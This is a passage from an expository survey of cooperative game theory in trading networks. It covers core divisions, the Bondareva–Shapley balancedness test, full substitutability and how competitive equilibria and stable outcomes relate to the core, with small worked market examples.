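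A test by Balinski and Gale identifies the corners. It uses a graph that links a buyer and a seller whenever their payoffs add up to exactly the gain from their trade. A core division is a corner if and only if every connected piece of this graph contains an agent with a payoff of 0. If some piece had no such agent, its buyers could all gain a small amount at the expense of its sellers, or the reverse, without breaking any constraint. At (3, 2), for example, the payoffs of buyer 1 and seller 2 also add up to exactly the gain from their trade, which connects all four agents. None of them has a payoff of 0, so this division is not a corner.

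Another procedure in the survey finds the corners using only the gains of the pairs. It takes the agents in some order and gives each the smallest payoff that satisfies the constraints with the agents before it. In the order buyer 2, seller 2, buyer 1, seller 1, the payoffs are 0, 4, 1 and 5, which is the corner (1, 0). Some orders give totals above 10 and must be discarded, but every corner comes from at least one order.

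The core of an assignment game is also a lattice. Take two core divisions and give each buyer the better of its two payoffs and each seller the worse of its two. Shapley and Shubik prove that the result is also in the core. Any buyer and seller together still get at least the gain from their trade, because they did in the division where the seller's payoff was worse, and the buyer now gets no less than it did there. The total is also unchanged, because for partners in an efficient allocation, any increase in the buyer's payoff from one division to the other is matched by an equal decrease in the seller's.

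In the pentagon, combining (6, 2) with (5, 4) in this way gives (6, 4), and favouring the sellers instead gives (5, 2). Repeating the step leads to one corner that is best for every buyer and worst for every seller, here (6, 4), and another that is the reverse, here (1, 0). All buyers prefer the same corner even though they compete with one another for houses. No two points of the core are further apart than these two corners. *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game* (2024) points out that unless the core is a single point, this lattice has infinitely many elements, so a standard theorem for describing finite lattices does not apply.

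Shapley and Shubik attribute the distance between the two corners to market-wide price changes. If every house price rises by the same amount, each pair's total gain stays the same and buyers have no new reason to switch houses. Prices can rise together until some buyer's gain reaches 0, or fall together until some seller's gain does. In their housing example, the sellers' total varies by $4,000 between the two corners, out of a surplus of $16,000. The core therefore leaves the division between buyers and sellers rather open, but restricts the division among the buyers or among the sellers more tightly.

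The supply chain has no such pair of corners. The highest core payoffs are 7 for P, 2 for D1 and 7 for B. Any two of these sum to more than 7, so no two of the three agents can get their highest payoffs at the same time. A dealer buys from the producer and sells to the final customer, and its interests do not coincide with either of theirs.

### Recent work on larger games

No formula for the core's corners is known for games in general. Grabisch and Tiwary (2026) report in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* that the core of a game with n agents has at most 2ⁿ − 2 facets (faces one dimension lower than the core) and at most n! corners, where n! is the number of orders in which the agents can arrive. With four agents these limits are 14 and 24, but the trapezoid has only four edges and four corners.

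Grabisch and Tiwary look for shorter descriptions of cores in games where only small coalitions create value of their own. They split each coalition's value into dividends, where a coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it. In the supply chain, the dividend is 7 for {P, D1, B} and 5 for {P, D2, B}. The whole market is worth 7, so its dividend is 7 − 7 − 5 = −5, which corrects for counting both dealers when only one is needed.

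If no group of two or more has a negative dividend, the core consists of the payoffs obtained by splitting each group's dividend among its members. Treating each member's share of each dividend as a variable gives a polytope in a larger space, and the core is its projection. This polytope can have far fewer faces than the core. When only groups of up to k agents have nonzero dividends, Grabisch and Tiwary describe the core of a game with n agents using a number of inequalities that grows like nᵏ. They obtain a similar result for a somewhat wider class in which some dividends may be negative. For 30 agents and k = 3, nᵏ is 27,000, while the original definition has more than a billion inequalities.

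Both results require the game to be convex, so they do not cover markets in which dealers compete. For instance, with D2 in the supply chain, splitting the positive dividends would distribute 12, and the rule does not determine who should bear the correction of −5.

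## When does a stable division exist?

The inequalities that define the core can contradict one another. The core is then empty, and every division of the surplus gives some group a reason to leave. This can happen with only three agents. Whether the core is empty depends only on the values of the coalitions, and linear programming provides an exact test. In a trading network, a condition on the agents' preferences guarantees a non-empty core, whatever the shape of the network.

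### A test for any game

Suppose for a moment that the agents can share more than w(N), and consider how much money it would take to give every coalition at least its value:

$$\min_x\; x(N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(C) \ge w(C) \ \text{ for every coalition } C.$$

The whole market is a coalition, so the minimum is never below w(N). If it equals w(N), any payoff vector that attains it is in the core. If it is higher, w(N) is too small to give every coalition at least what it could obtain on its own, and the core is empty.

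This is a linear programme, so it has a dual, which is another linear programme with the same optimal value. The dual puts a weight on each coalition:

$$\max_\lambda\; \sum_C \lambda_C\, w(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{C \ni i} \lambda_C = 1 \ \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \lambda_C \ge 0.$$

Weights that meet these conditions are called balancing weights. *Competitive Outcomes and the Inner Core of NTU Market Games* (Brangewitz and Gamp, 2011) interprets them as shares of time. Each agent divides one unit of time among the coalitions it belongs to, and all members of a coalition must give that coalition the same amount. In the dual, a coalition that gets half of each member's time earns half of its value.

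The Bondareva–Shapley theorem follows: the core is non-empty exactly when

$$\sum_C \lambda_C\, w(C) \le w(N) \quad \text{for all balancing weights } \lambda.$$

Game theorists call a game with this property balanced. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley discovered the theorem independently in the 1960s. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) states that Bondareva derived it from linear programming duality. Shapley's *On balanced sets and cores* (1967) contains a short proof that uses convex cones instead.

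One direction of the theorem needs only addition. If x is in the core, then for any balancing weights

$$\sum_C \lambda_C\, w(C) \;\le\; \sum_C \lambda_C\, x(C) \;=\; \sum_{i \in N} x_i \sum_{C \ni i} \lambda_C \;=\; x(N) \;=\; w(N).$$

Conversely, if no balancing weights yield more than w(N), then by duality the minimum of the original programme is w(N), so some payoff vector totals w(N) and gives every coalition at least its worth.

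In the supply chain with two dealers, every coalition with a positive value includes the producer P. Since P has only one unit of time, the weights on these coalitions add up to at most 1, so no schedule can yield more than 7. The same reasoning applies to any trading network in which one agent belongs to every coalition with a positive value. Giving that agent the whole surplus is then a core division.

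If every weight is 0 or 1, each agent spends all its time in one coalition, and the balancedness condition amounts to superadditivity, which every trading network satisfies. But balancedness must also hold when agents split their time among coalitions, and some trading networks fail this requirement.

The theorem requires transferable utility. As Bludov and Musin explain, Herbert Scarf extended the notion of a balanced game to games without it and proved that every balanced game still has a non-empty core. But without transferable utility, a game that isn't balanced may also have a non-empty core.

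### A ring of three traders

Suppose agent 1 can sell to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 1. Each agent has time to buy or sell but not both, so doing both has a value of minus infinity. A purchase is worth 2 to the buyer and a sale costs the seller nothing, so each trade creates a surplus of 2.

Any two of the three trades have an agent in common, so only one trade can happen. The whole market is therefore worth 2, the same as each pair. A core division would have to satisfy

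$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 2, \qquad x_2 + x_3 \ge 2, \qquad x_1 + x_3 \ge 2.$$

Adding these inequalities counts every agent twice and gives 2x(N) ≥ 6, so the agents would need a total of at least 3. They have only 2, so the core is empty. Balancing weights of ½ on each pair show the same thing, because ½ × (2 + 2 + 2) = 3 > 2.

If agents 1 and 2 trade and get 1 each, agent 3 can offer agent 1 a payoff of 1½ and keep ½. Agent 2 now has nothing and can offer agent 3 a payoff of 1 to trade with it instead. The bidding never reaches a division that all three accept, because in any division of 2 the agent with the highest payoff has at least ⅔. The other two then have at most 1⅓ between them and could earn 2 by trading with each other.

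The ring shape alone does not cause this. If each agent had time for both a purchase and a sale, all three trades would happen and create 6. Payoffs of 2 each would be in the core, because every pair would get 4 and could earn only 2 alone. A ring of four agents with time for one trade each also has a stable division. Two trades can happen at once, so the agents share 4. No coalition can improve on payoffs of 1 each, because it can carry out at most one trade for every two members.

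### Keeping the ring together

The three traders might still stay together if leaving is costly. Suppose that any coalition smaller than the whole market must pay ε to leave. The constraints become

$$x(C) \ge w(C) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every coalition } C \ne N,$$

while the payoffs must still add up to w(N). The least core consists of the payoff vectors that satisfy these constraints for the smallest ε that allows any solution. In the ring, adding the three pair constraints gives 4 ≥ 6 − 3ε, so ε must be at least ⅔. At ε = ⅔, each pair must get exactly 4/3, which leaves only one division, ⅔ for each agent. If finding a partner and drawing up a new contract costs a pair ⅔ or more, no pair gains by leaving this division. At any lower cost, every division gives some pair a reason to leave.

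An outsider could instead pay the three agents a subsidy on condition that they all stay in the agreement. In any game, the smallest sufficient subsidy is the linear programme's minimum value minus w(N). In the ring this is 3 − 2 = 1, and the only stable division gives each agent 1. For example, agents 1 and 2 trade and get 1 each, while agent 3 gets the whole subsidy in return for not bidding for a partner.

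The conflict would also disappear if the agents could trade at half size. All three trades could then happen at once, with each agent using half its capacity to buy and half to sell. The total would be 3, or 1 each. Taking turns at full-size trades would not produce this total, because only one pair can trade at a time.

Bludov and Musin define the fractional core as the payoff vectors that no coalition can improve upon and that the agents could reach by dividing their time among coalitions. The fractional core is never empty. In their example, three players lose 10, 15 and 20 if they act alone, while the pairs lose 22, 28 and 32. If all three lose 35 together, the core contains the division in which they lose 8, 12 and 15. If they lose 100 together, the core is empty, but the fractional core contains losses of 9, 13 and 19, with each pair's losses adding up to what that pair would lose by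 itself.

### Full substitutability

The agents in the ring treat buying and selling as substitutes. Suppose agent 1 can sell at a price of 1 or buy at a price of 1½. Selling yields 1 and buying yields 2 − 1½ = ½, so the agent sells. If the purchase price falls to ½, buying yields 1½, so the agent buys instead. By contrast, a dealer in the supply chain becomes more willing to sell when its purchases get cheaper.

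An agent's preferences are fully substitutable if it treats its purchases as substitutes for each other, its sales as substitutes for each other, and purchases and sales as complements. Finster and colleagues state the condition in terms of price changes:

- If some purchases become cheaper, the agent makes no new purchases among those whose prices stayed the same, and it keeps all its sales.
- If some sales start to pay more, the agent makes no new sales among those whose prices stayed the same, and it keeps all its purchases.

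When several choices are equally good, at least one of the best choices at the new prices must fit this description. If a purchase counts as +1 and a sale as −1, the two parts of full substitutability combine into the usual condition for substitutes, that a rise in some prices never reduces the agent's demand for anything else.

Many ordinary preferences meet the condition. An agent that only buys and wants at most one item always meets it. Hatfield and colleagues also mention markets for identical units in which each additional unit is worth less to a buyer and costs more for a producer to make or a dealer to handle.

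The used-car dealer with a separate preparation cost for each pairing of car and request also meets the condition. If the dealer ignores a new request, or fills it with a car it wasn't already planning to buy, the rest of its plan stays the same. If the dealer fills it with a car already in the plan, the remaining cars and requests are affected exactly as if that car had left the market. This is a smaller problem of the same kind, so Hatfield and colleagues can prove the result by induction on the number of cars and requests.

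Economies of scale violate the condition. A producer with a large fixed cost may be willing to sell several units at a certain price but not just one, so a rise in the price of one unit can lead it to sell others as well. Shared capacity can also violate the condition. In Hatfield and colleagues' example, a bakery makes white bread from white flour and brown bread from brown flour. When it gets an opportunity to sell brown bread, it may shift capacity away from white bread and buy less white flour. The new sale then leads it to give up a purchase, much as the traders in the ring give up a sale to make a purchase.

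### Prices for every possible trade

A competitive equilibrium consists of a set of trades and a price for every possible trade, including those that do not happen, such that each agent's trades in the set are its best choice at those prices. The buyer and seller must both want each trade that happens and both be content without each trade that doesn't.

Suppose that either dealer in the supply chain can buy a unit from P for 5 and sell it to B for 7. P and B don't mind which dealer they use. D1 makes 7 − 5 − 1 = 1 by trading, and D2 would lose 1. The route through D1 is therefore an equilibrium at these prices.

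If D1 buys at 4 and sells at 9, no prices for D2's trades can complete an equilibrium. P would prefer to sell to D2 at any price above 4, and B would prefer to buy from D2 at any price below 9. D2's buying price would therefore have to be at most 4 and its selling price at least 9. But D2 would then gain at least 9 − 4 − 3 = 2 by trading, so it would not stay idle.

Hatfield and colleagues prove that a competitive equilibrium exists whenever all agents' preferences are fully substitutable. The theorem holds for any network, including those where goods can pass in a circle from one dealer to another. The proof turns the network into the kind of labour market that Kelso and Crawford studied. Each agent becomes a firm, and each possible trade becomes a worker. If the worker works for the trade's buyer, the trade happens. If the worker works for its seller, it does not.

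In the supply chain, D1 employs the worker for its purchase from P, and B employs the worker for its purchase from D1. The sellers, P and D2, keep the workers for D2's two possible trades. Each worker's wage becomes the price of the corresponding trade.

This translation turns complements into substitutes. A dealer who buys more wants to sell more. As a firm, the same dealer hires more workers for its purchases and keeps fewer of the workers for its possible sales, so the workers are substitutes. Kelso and Crawford's existence theorem then applies, after two adjustments. Hatfield and colleagues replace infinite losses, which the older model rules out, with finite ones, and ensure that every worker has a job with either the buyer or the seller.

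### From equilibrium to the core

Every competitive equilibrium gives the agents payoffs in the core. Let p be the equilibrium prices and x the resulting payoffs. Take any coalition C and let Φ be its best set of internal trades. Each member could have chosen its own part of Φ at the equilibrium prices, but its actual choice was at least as good:

$$x_i \;\ge\; v_i(\Phi_i) + \sum_{\omega \in \Phi,\ i\ \text{sells}} p_\omega \;-\; \sum_{\omega \in \Phi,\ i\ \text{buys}} p_\omega .$$

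Now add these inequalities over the members of C. Both parties to every trade in Φ belong to C, so the payments cancel:

$$x(C) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in C} v_i(\Phi_i) \;=\; w(C).$$

For the whole market, this gives x(N) ≥ w(N). The payoffs add up to the social welfare of the equilibrium trades, which cannot exceed w(N). Hence x(N) = w(N), so the equilibrium is efficient and x is in the core.

The coalition's plan may include trades that do not happen in equilibrium, so those trades need prices too. The proof does not use full substitutability, so any market with a competitive equilibrium has a non-empty core. The ring of three traders, whose core is empty, therefore has no competitive equilibrium. Under full substitutability, the existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium, so the core is never empty.

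Full substitutability still holds when agents are removed from the market. A remaining agent who loses a possible purchase behaves as if the price were too high to consider, and one who loses a possible sale behaves as if the price were very low. The condition already covers all prices, including these. The core of every submarket is therefore also non-empty, and game theorists call such a game totally balanced.

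A game can be balanced without being totally balanced. Suppose a fourth agent joins the ring of three and can buy from agent 1 in a trade that is also worth 2. Agents 1 and 4 can now trade while agents 2 and 3 trade, so the surplus is 4 and payoffs of 1 each are in the core. But without the fourth agent, the other three form the original ring, which has no stable division.

### Market games

Total balancedness also characterises a more traditional kind of market, in which traders exchange goods and money and their utility for goods is continuous and concave. Concavity means that an average of two bundles is worth at least as much as the average of their values. Shapley and Shubik's *On Market Games* calls the cooperative games that arise from such markets "market games" and proves that these are exactly the totally balanced games.

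To see why a market game is balanced, take any balancing weights and the best allocation of goods within each coalition. Give each trader the weighted average of its bundles across its coalitions. The weights on each trader's coalitions add up to 1, so these average bundles use exactly the goods the traders own. By concavity, the traders' total utility is at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' values, so the weighted sum cannot exceed w(N). The same argument applies to every smaller group.

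Conversely, any totally balanced game can be generated by a market in which each agent owns one unit of its own time. A coalition can pool its members' time and divide it among smaller groups in any way that balancing weights allow. Total balancedness ensures that this yields no more than the coalition's original value, so the market generates the original game. Brangewitz and Gamp describe a similar construction for games without transferable utility, in which each agent owns one unit of a personal input that coalitions turn into payoffs.

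The game of a trading network with full substitutability is therefore also the game of some market with divisible goods, although the trades in the network are indivisible. In the ring of three, averaging would require each agent to make half a purchase and half a sale, which is impossible. Under full substitutability, some set of whole trades always does at least as well as such an average.

### When preferences are not fully substitutable

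Hatfield and colleagues also prove a maximal-domain theorem about how far the condition can be relaxed. It uses their notion of a stable outcome, a set of priced trades from which no agent wants to drop a trade and to which no group wants to add new ones. When adding trades, members of a group may keep some of their existing trades and drop others.

The theorem assumes at least four agents, each of whom could buy from and sell to every other. If one agent's preferences are not fully substitutable, one can choose fully substitutable preferences for all the others such that no stable outcome exists. Each of the others can have preferences as simple as those of a collection of separate one-unit buyers, sellers and dealers. Since every competitive equilibrium leads to a stable outcome, such a market has no competitive equilibrium either.

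One of Hatfield and colleagues' examples can be read as a market for land. A builder values two adjacent plots at 1 million together but has no use for just one. A farmer would pay up to ¾ million for either plot and gains nothing from a second. Each plot has a different owner, who values it at 0.

No outcome is stable. If the builder buys both plots, the total price is at most 1, so one owner gets at most ½. The farmer can offer that owner ⅝ and gain ⅛. If the farmer buys a plot, the builder can offer that plot's owner ⅞ and the other owner 1/16, and both owners would accept. If nobody trades, the farmer and either owner can gain by trading.

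The core of this market is also empty. The best use of the land yields 1, which the builder and the two owners can achieve without the farmer, so the farmer must get 0. Each owner and the farmer could earn ¾ together, so with the farmer getting 0, each owner must get at least ¾. The two owners would then need at least 1½ between them, more than the total surplus of 1.

A market can have a stable outcome even when full substitutability fails. The ring of four traders violates the condition in the same way as the ring of three, but it has a stable outcome in which two pairs trade and every agent gets 1. The theorem shows only that when an agent's preferences violate the condition, no stable outcome exists for some choice of the other agents' preferences. Finster and colleagues point out that full substitutability is a special case of a theory by Elizabeth Baldwin and Paul Klemperer, which identifies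 further classes of preferences for which an equilibrium exists.

A core can exist without an equilibrium even in a market with two agents. Suppose a seller and a buyer have two possible trades. The buyer gets a value of 3 from making one trade or both, and the seller has a cost of 4 for making one trade or both. The cost exceeds the value in every case, so the efficient allocation is not to trade. Each agent can get 0 alone, and the two can get a total of 0 together, so the core is {(0, 0)}.

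But no prices support this allocation. Each price must be at least 3 to deter the buyer, but the two prices must add up to at most 4 to deter the seller from making both trades. The seller's fixed cost causes this conflict. If both prices are 3½, the seller wants to make both sales, but if one price falls to 0, it no longer wants to make the other sale. If the agents had only one possible trade, any price from 3 to 4 would deter both of them.

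In this example, doing nothing is both stable and in the core. An online appendix by Hatfield and colleagues gives a case in which no outcome is both. A seller has a cost of 2 for either of two trades and 6 for both, while the buyer values both together at 7 and one alone at 0. Making both trades creates a surplus of 1, and any total price between 6 and 7 gives core payoffs. However, the seller would drop one of the trades unless each price were at least 4, the extra cost of making it, and the total would then be at least 8, which is more than the buyer's value of 7. The only stable outcome is therefore no trade, which is not in the core because the agents could share a surplus of 1.

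### A test for equilibrium

Linear programming can also determine whether a competitive equilibrium exists. The core test divides agents' time among coalitions, and each coalition carries out a complete set of trades. The equilibrium test instead allows each agent to mix its own sets of trades. Let αᵢ(Φ) be the weight that agent i puts on a set Φ of its possible trades Ωᵢ, and consider

$$\max_\alpha\; \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{\Phi \subseteq \Omega_i} \alpha_i(\Phi)\, v_i(\Phi).$$

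Each agent's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For every trade, the buyer and seller must put equal total weight on the sets that include it. Sets valued at minus infinity get no weight. An efficient allocation corresponds to a solution in which all weights are 0 or 1, so the maximum is at least w(N). A competitive equilibrium exists exactly when the maximum equals w(N).

The proof again uses duality. The dual programme chooses prices to minimise the sum of the agents' highest attainable utilities. At equilibrium prices, this sum equals the social welfare of the trades, w(N), so the maximum above cannot exceed w(N). Conversely, if the minimum is w(N), consider an efficient allocation at prices that attain it. The agents' actual utilities also add up to w(N), and no agent's utility exceeds the highest that agent can attain. Every agent is therefore making a best choice, so the prices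 and the allocation form an equilibrium.

*Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (Harks, 2019) derives a test of this kind for trading networks with non-negative prices, assuming that an extra purchase never makes a buyer worse off. It also derives an earlier result by Bikhchandani and Mamer for markets in which buyers choose among items for sale. The test above does not need the assumption about buyers, because it requires the two sides of each trade to match exactly and allows negative prices.

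For the two parallel trades, the buyer can put weight ½ on making each trade alone, which yields 3. The seller can put weight ½ on making both trades and ½ on making neither, which yields −2. Each trade then has weight ½ on both sides, and the total of 1 exceeds w(N) = 0, which confirms that no equilibrium exists. The core test allows no such gain, because the buyer and seller must agree on the same set of trades whenever they act as a coalition.

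Any plan allowed in the core test is also allowed in the equilibrium test, since an agent can copy the trades it would make in each coalition and use the same weights. The optimal value of the equilibrium test is therefore at least that of the core test, which is at least w(N).

| Market | w(N) | Core test | Equilibrium test | Core | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain with two dealers | 7 | 7 | 7 | Non-empty | Exists |
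| Ring of three traders | 2 | 3 | 3 | Empty | None |
| Builder, farmer and two plots | 1 | 1¼ | 1¼ | Empty | None |
| Two parallel trades | 0 | 0 | 1 | Non-empty | None |

With full substitutability, all three numbers are always equal. Candogan, Epitropou and Vohra (2016), in *Competitive Equilibrium and Trading Networks*, use the same condition to turn the search for an efficient allocation into a network flow problem, which makes it possible to use standard flow algorithms.

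## Which core divisions can prices bring about?

A core division lists the agents' payoffs, and prices can bring about every such division, whichever efficient allocation the agents carry out. This holds even though agents in a trading network normally pay each other through the prices of their trades, so an agent that makes no trade cannot receive money this way, and two agents that do not trade with each other cannot pay each other directly. For many core divisions, however, no such prices can belong to a competitive equilibrium, in which every agent makes its best choice at the going prices.

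### Paying out a core division

Take a core division x and an efficient allocation. By the argument about the core's dimension, each group of agents connected by trades gets exactly the surplus that those trades produce, so no money has to move between groups.

Within a group, prices can produce any division x of the group's surplus. Choose trades that connect all the group's members without forming a loop (a spanning tree), and set the prices of the group's other trades to 0. At least one agent makes only one of the chosen trades. Set the price of that trade so that the agent gets its payoff in x, then remove the agent and the trade, and repeat until one agent is left. That agent also gets its payoff in x, because the payoffs in the group add up to the group's surplus.

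In the version of the three-trader ring where each trader has time for both a purchase and a sale, agent 1 sells to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 1. Each purchase is worth 2 to the buyer. Payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 are in the core, because every pair gets at least 2. These payoffs result if agent 3 sells to agent 1 at a price of 0 and the other two sales are each made at a price of 2. Agent 1 then gains 2 from its purchase and 2 from its sale, agent 2 breaks even on its purchase and gets 2 for its sale, and agent 3 breaks even on its purchase and gets nothing for its sale. Raising all three prices by the same amount would change nobody's payoff, so a core division does not determine the prices when trades form a loop.

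Finster and colleagues prove the result differently in the February 2026 version of their paper. (A revision from December 2026 omits the results on the core.) They start from equilibrium prices and repeatedly move money from one agent to another along a path of trades. To move 1 from B to P in the supply chain, for example, they would raise both prices by 1. P receives 1 more, B pays 1 more, and D1 both pays and receives 1 more, so its payoff stays the same. This proof needs full substitutability to guarantee that equilibrium prices exist, whereas the spanning tree argument works for any preferences.

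The choice of efficient allocation does not matter. If D2's handling cost were also 1, payoffs of 4 for P and 3 for B would be in the core. P could sell at 6 and B could buy at 7, with either dealer handling the good.

If a coalition can improve on a division with side payments, some group within it can also do so without them. The coalition's best trades split it into groups, and at least one group produces more than its members currently get. If that group is a single agent, it can stop trading. Otherwise, the group's trades connect its members, so prices alone can make all of them better off. The core is therefore the same whether agents can pay anyone or only their trading partners. Side payments add only divisions outside the core. For example, splitting the 7 in the supply chain equally would require someone to pay 1¾ to D2 for doing nothing, and the other three could do better without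 D2.

### A seller with a unit to spare

A competitive equilibrium must also include prices for trades that do not happen. The December revision by Finster and colleagues contains a small market in which this requirement rules out almost every core division. A buyer and a seller have two possible trades, x and y. The buyer values either trade at 1 and can make only one. The seller can make one or both at no cost.

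The surplus is 1, and neither agent can earn anything alone, so every split of the surplus is in the core. Prices can produce any of these splits. For example, if the agents carry out x at a price of ½, each gets ½. But ½ cannot be an equilibrium price for x. The seller could also make trade y and would want to at any positive price, so the price of y must be 0 or less. The buyer would then prefer y to x unless x cost no more than y, and the seller would not accept a negative price for x. Both prices must therefore be 0, and the buyer gets the entire surplus.

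The seller's spare capacity causes this result. If the seller had only one unit, it could not add y to x, and the two trades could share any price from 0 to 1. Every core division would then be an equilibrium division. The second unit does not change the seller's position in the core, because the buyer has nobody else to buy from. In equilibrium, the seller takes prices as given and does not hold back a unit to keep the price up.

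A price of ½ can still result from bargaining. In a game that Finster and colleagues study, the buyer and seller each name a price for every possible trade, and a trade happens if the two prices are equal. Suppose the buyer offers ½ for x and 0 for y, while the seller asks ½ for each. Only x happens. The buyer could switch to y but would pay the same price. The seller could sell y as well by asking 0 for it, but would gain nothing. Neither can do better by changing its own offers, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

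The two offers for y are ½ apart, and such gaps limit how far the outcome can be from a competitive equilibrium. Each possible trade can be priced at the midpoint between its two offers. Finster and colleagues prove that, under full substitutability, some list of equilibrium prices differs from these midpoints by no more than the sum of all the gaps, and any lost welfare counts towards the same limit. Here the midpoints are ½ for x and ¼ for y, and the equilibrium prices are both 0. The largest difference is therefore ½, which equals the limit.

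### A buyer who can drop a unit

Core and equilibrium can also differ when every possible trade happens. Suppose a buyer values a first unit at 3 and a second at 1, and a seller can supply both at no cost. Trading both units is efficient and creates a surplus of 4. Every split of this surplus is in the core, even the one where the seller charges 2 per unit and takes it all. That split is not an equilibrium, because at 2 per unit the buyer would rather buy only one.

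At 2 per unit, however, the buyer would rather buy only one unit and gain 1. The buyer will buy both only if neither price is above 1, the value of the second unit. The seller can therefore get at most 2 in equilibrium, and the buyer gets at least 2. In the core, the seller can get as much as 4, because the buyer's only alternative to buying both units at that price is to leave with nothing. If the two units were sold as a package in a single trade, any price from 0 to 4 would be an equilibrium price.

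An example by Hatfield and colleagues shows the same effect on the seller's side. One unit costs the seller nothing and two cost 3, while the buyer values one unit at 5 and two at 9. Trading both units yields a total gain of 6. At a price of 2 per unit, the seller gets 1 and the buyer gets 5, which is a core division. But at that price the seller would rather sell only one unit and get 2. In equilibrium, each price must be at least 3, the extra cost of the second unit, and at most 4, the extra value of that unit to the buyer.

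| Market | Surplus | Seller's payoff in the core | Seller's payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer wants one of two free units | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Units worth 3 and 1, no costs | 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Units worth 5 and 4, costs of 0 and 3 | 6 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 5 |

All the preferences in the table are fully substitutable. The equilibrium payoffs can lie at one end of the core or in the middle, depending on whose second unit matters at the margin.

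### Equilibrium, stability and the core

Stable outcomes, which nobody wants to change by dropping or adding trades, need no prices for unused trades. Under full substitutability, the three concepts have a simple order:

$$\text{equilibrium payoffs} \;=\; \text{payoffs of stable outcomes} \;\subseteq\; \text{core payoffs}.$$

Every competitive equilibrium gives a stable outcome, whatever the preferences. No agent wants to drop a trade, since it is already making its best choice at the equilibrium prices. Suppose a group could add new trades at prices of its own, with each member free to keep or drop its old trades, and every member would gain. Making the new trades at the equilibrium prices instead would only redistribute the gains within the group, because the buyer and seller of each new trade both belong to it. The total gain would still be positive, so at least one member would gain at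 the equilibrium prices too. But that member was already making its best choice at those prices, so no such group can exist.

The converse needs full substitutability. Given a stable outcome, Hatfield and colleagues look for prices for the unused trades in a new market that contains only those trades. An agent's value for a set of these is the most it can get by combining them with any of its existing trades. Preferences in the new market are still fully substitutable, so it has an equilibrium. At least one of its equilibria involves no trade, because otherwise some group would have wanted to add trades to the original outcome. The prices in that equilibrium are the missing prices. In the labour market of Kelso and Crawford, one can find the missing wages one at a time, since each worker has only one job, but here an agent's interest in one unused trade can depend on the prices of the others.

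Under full substitutability, stable outcomes are in the core because they are equilibrium outcomes, which are always in the core. Hatfield and colleagues prove that for any core outcome there is a stable outcome with the same trades. Core and stable outcomes therefore differ only in how much money each participant gets.

The extra restrictions arise because stability lets the members of an objecting coalition keep any of their existing trades, whereas a coalition that objects to a core division must give up every trade with outsiders. In the market with a spare unit, suppose the agents trade x at ½, and the buyer proposes to buy y at ¼. The seller accepts because it would like to make both sales. The buyer, who wants only one unit, then drops x, and the seller is left with ¼.

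Hatfield and colleagues count this as a successful objection, although the seller loses and would refuse if they foresaw the buyer's next move. They also mention a weaker concept, group stability, which requires the objecting agents to agree on which old trades to keep. The price of ½ would be stable under that rule, because the buyer and seller cannot both gain when their total stays at 1. The case against core divisions outside equilibrium is therefore weaker here than in the market where the buyer drops a unit, because there the buyer can act alone.

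The form of contracts also determines which trades an agent can keep with outsiders when it joins a coalition. In *On the Structure of Cooperative and Competitive Solutions*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2014) study markets in which buyers and sellers trade many units of several goods. In one of their examples, a seller delivers nine units of good 1 and one unit of good 3 to buyer 2. Suppose the seller wants to form a coalition with buyer 1 that excludes buyer 2. If contracts cover single units, the seller can cut its delivery of good 1 from nine units to five and keep the rest of its trade with buyer 2. If there is one contract for each good, it must deliver all nine units of good 1 or none. If a single contract covers everything, it must keep the whole deal or end it.

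More flexible contracts give coalitions more ways to object, so fewer divisions are stable. Arribillaga and colleagues show that the stable payoffs under the three kinds of contract form nested sets, which all lie within the core and contain the equilibrium payoffs. In some markets, all of these sets are different. Likewise, in the example of the buyer who drops a unit, the seller can take more than 2 only if the contract ties the two units together.

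### When the core contains nothing else

In the assignment game, where each buyer and each seller makes at most one trade, equilibrium, stability and the core all give the same payoffs. Shapley and Shubik proved in 1971 that the core and equilibrium payoffs are the same. All three agree because an agent with at most one trade has few alternatives. It can stop trading or switch to another partner, but it can't drop part of its business or add to it.

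Suppose x is a core division, and consider a seller i and a buyer j who do not trade with each other. The house costs the seller cᵢ and is worth hᵢⱼ to the buyer. An equilibrium needs a price p for this unused trade at which neither wants to switch:

$$p - c_i \le x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{ij} - p \le x_j .$$

Such a price exists exactly when hᵢⱼ − cᵢ ≤ xᵢ + xⱼ. If the trade would produce a gain, this inequality is the core constraint for the pair. Otherwise, it holds because no payoff is negative. The price p = cᵢ + xᵢ always works, so each seller can ask every buyer the same price. Every core division is therefore an equilibrium division. The set of stable payoffs lies between the set of equilibrium divisions and the core, so all three sets are equal.

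The core of the supply chain with two dealers also contains only equilibrium divisions, although the chain is not an assignment game. For any core division, we can give D2's two possible trades the same prices as D1's. P and B then have no reason to change dealers. D2 has no reason to trade, because D1's margin in the core is at most D2's handling cost of 3. Neither dealer can gain by making only one of its two trades, because a dealer cannot buy without selling or sell without buying.

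Competition can make the core and equilibrium divisions coincide even when agents trade several units. This happens if the market with a spare unit gains a second seller and a second buyer, identical to the first two, and either buyer can deal with either seller. One seller could then serve both buyers, so removing either seller alone would not reduce the total gains from trade. Each seller therefore gets 0 in the core, as in equilibrium.

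Doubling the market with units worth 3 and 1 gives two buyers and two sellers, and each seller has two units. The surplus is 8. Without one seller, each buyer would get one unit and the surplus would be 6, so neither seller can get more than 2 in the core. This is also the most a seller can get in equilibrium. The other constraints require the two sellers to get equal payoffs, and the two buyers as well, so the core again contains only equilibrium divisions. Arribillaga and colleagues cite a more general result by Massó and Neme that, in their markets, the payoffs stable under unit-by-unit contracts coincide with the equilibrium payoffs once there are two copies of every agent. The small markets have additional core divisions because a seller without rivals has bargaining power.

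### Different markets with the same core

The core depends only on the values of the coalitions, but equilibrium prices depend on more than that. Consider three markets in which a buyer and a seller have two possible trades, no costs and a surplus of 1:

- The seller can make both trades and the buyer wants only one. Equilibrium gives everything to the buyer.
- The seller can make only one trade, and the buyer wants only one. Any split is an equilibrium division.
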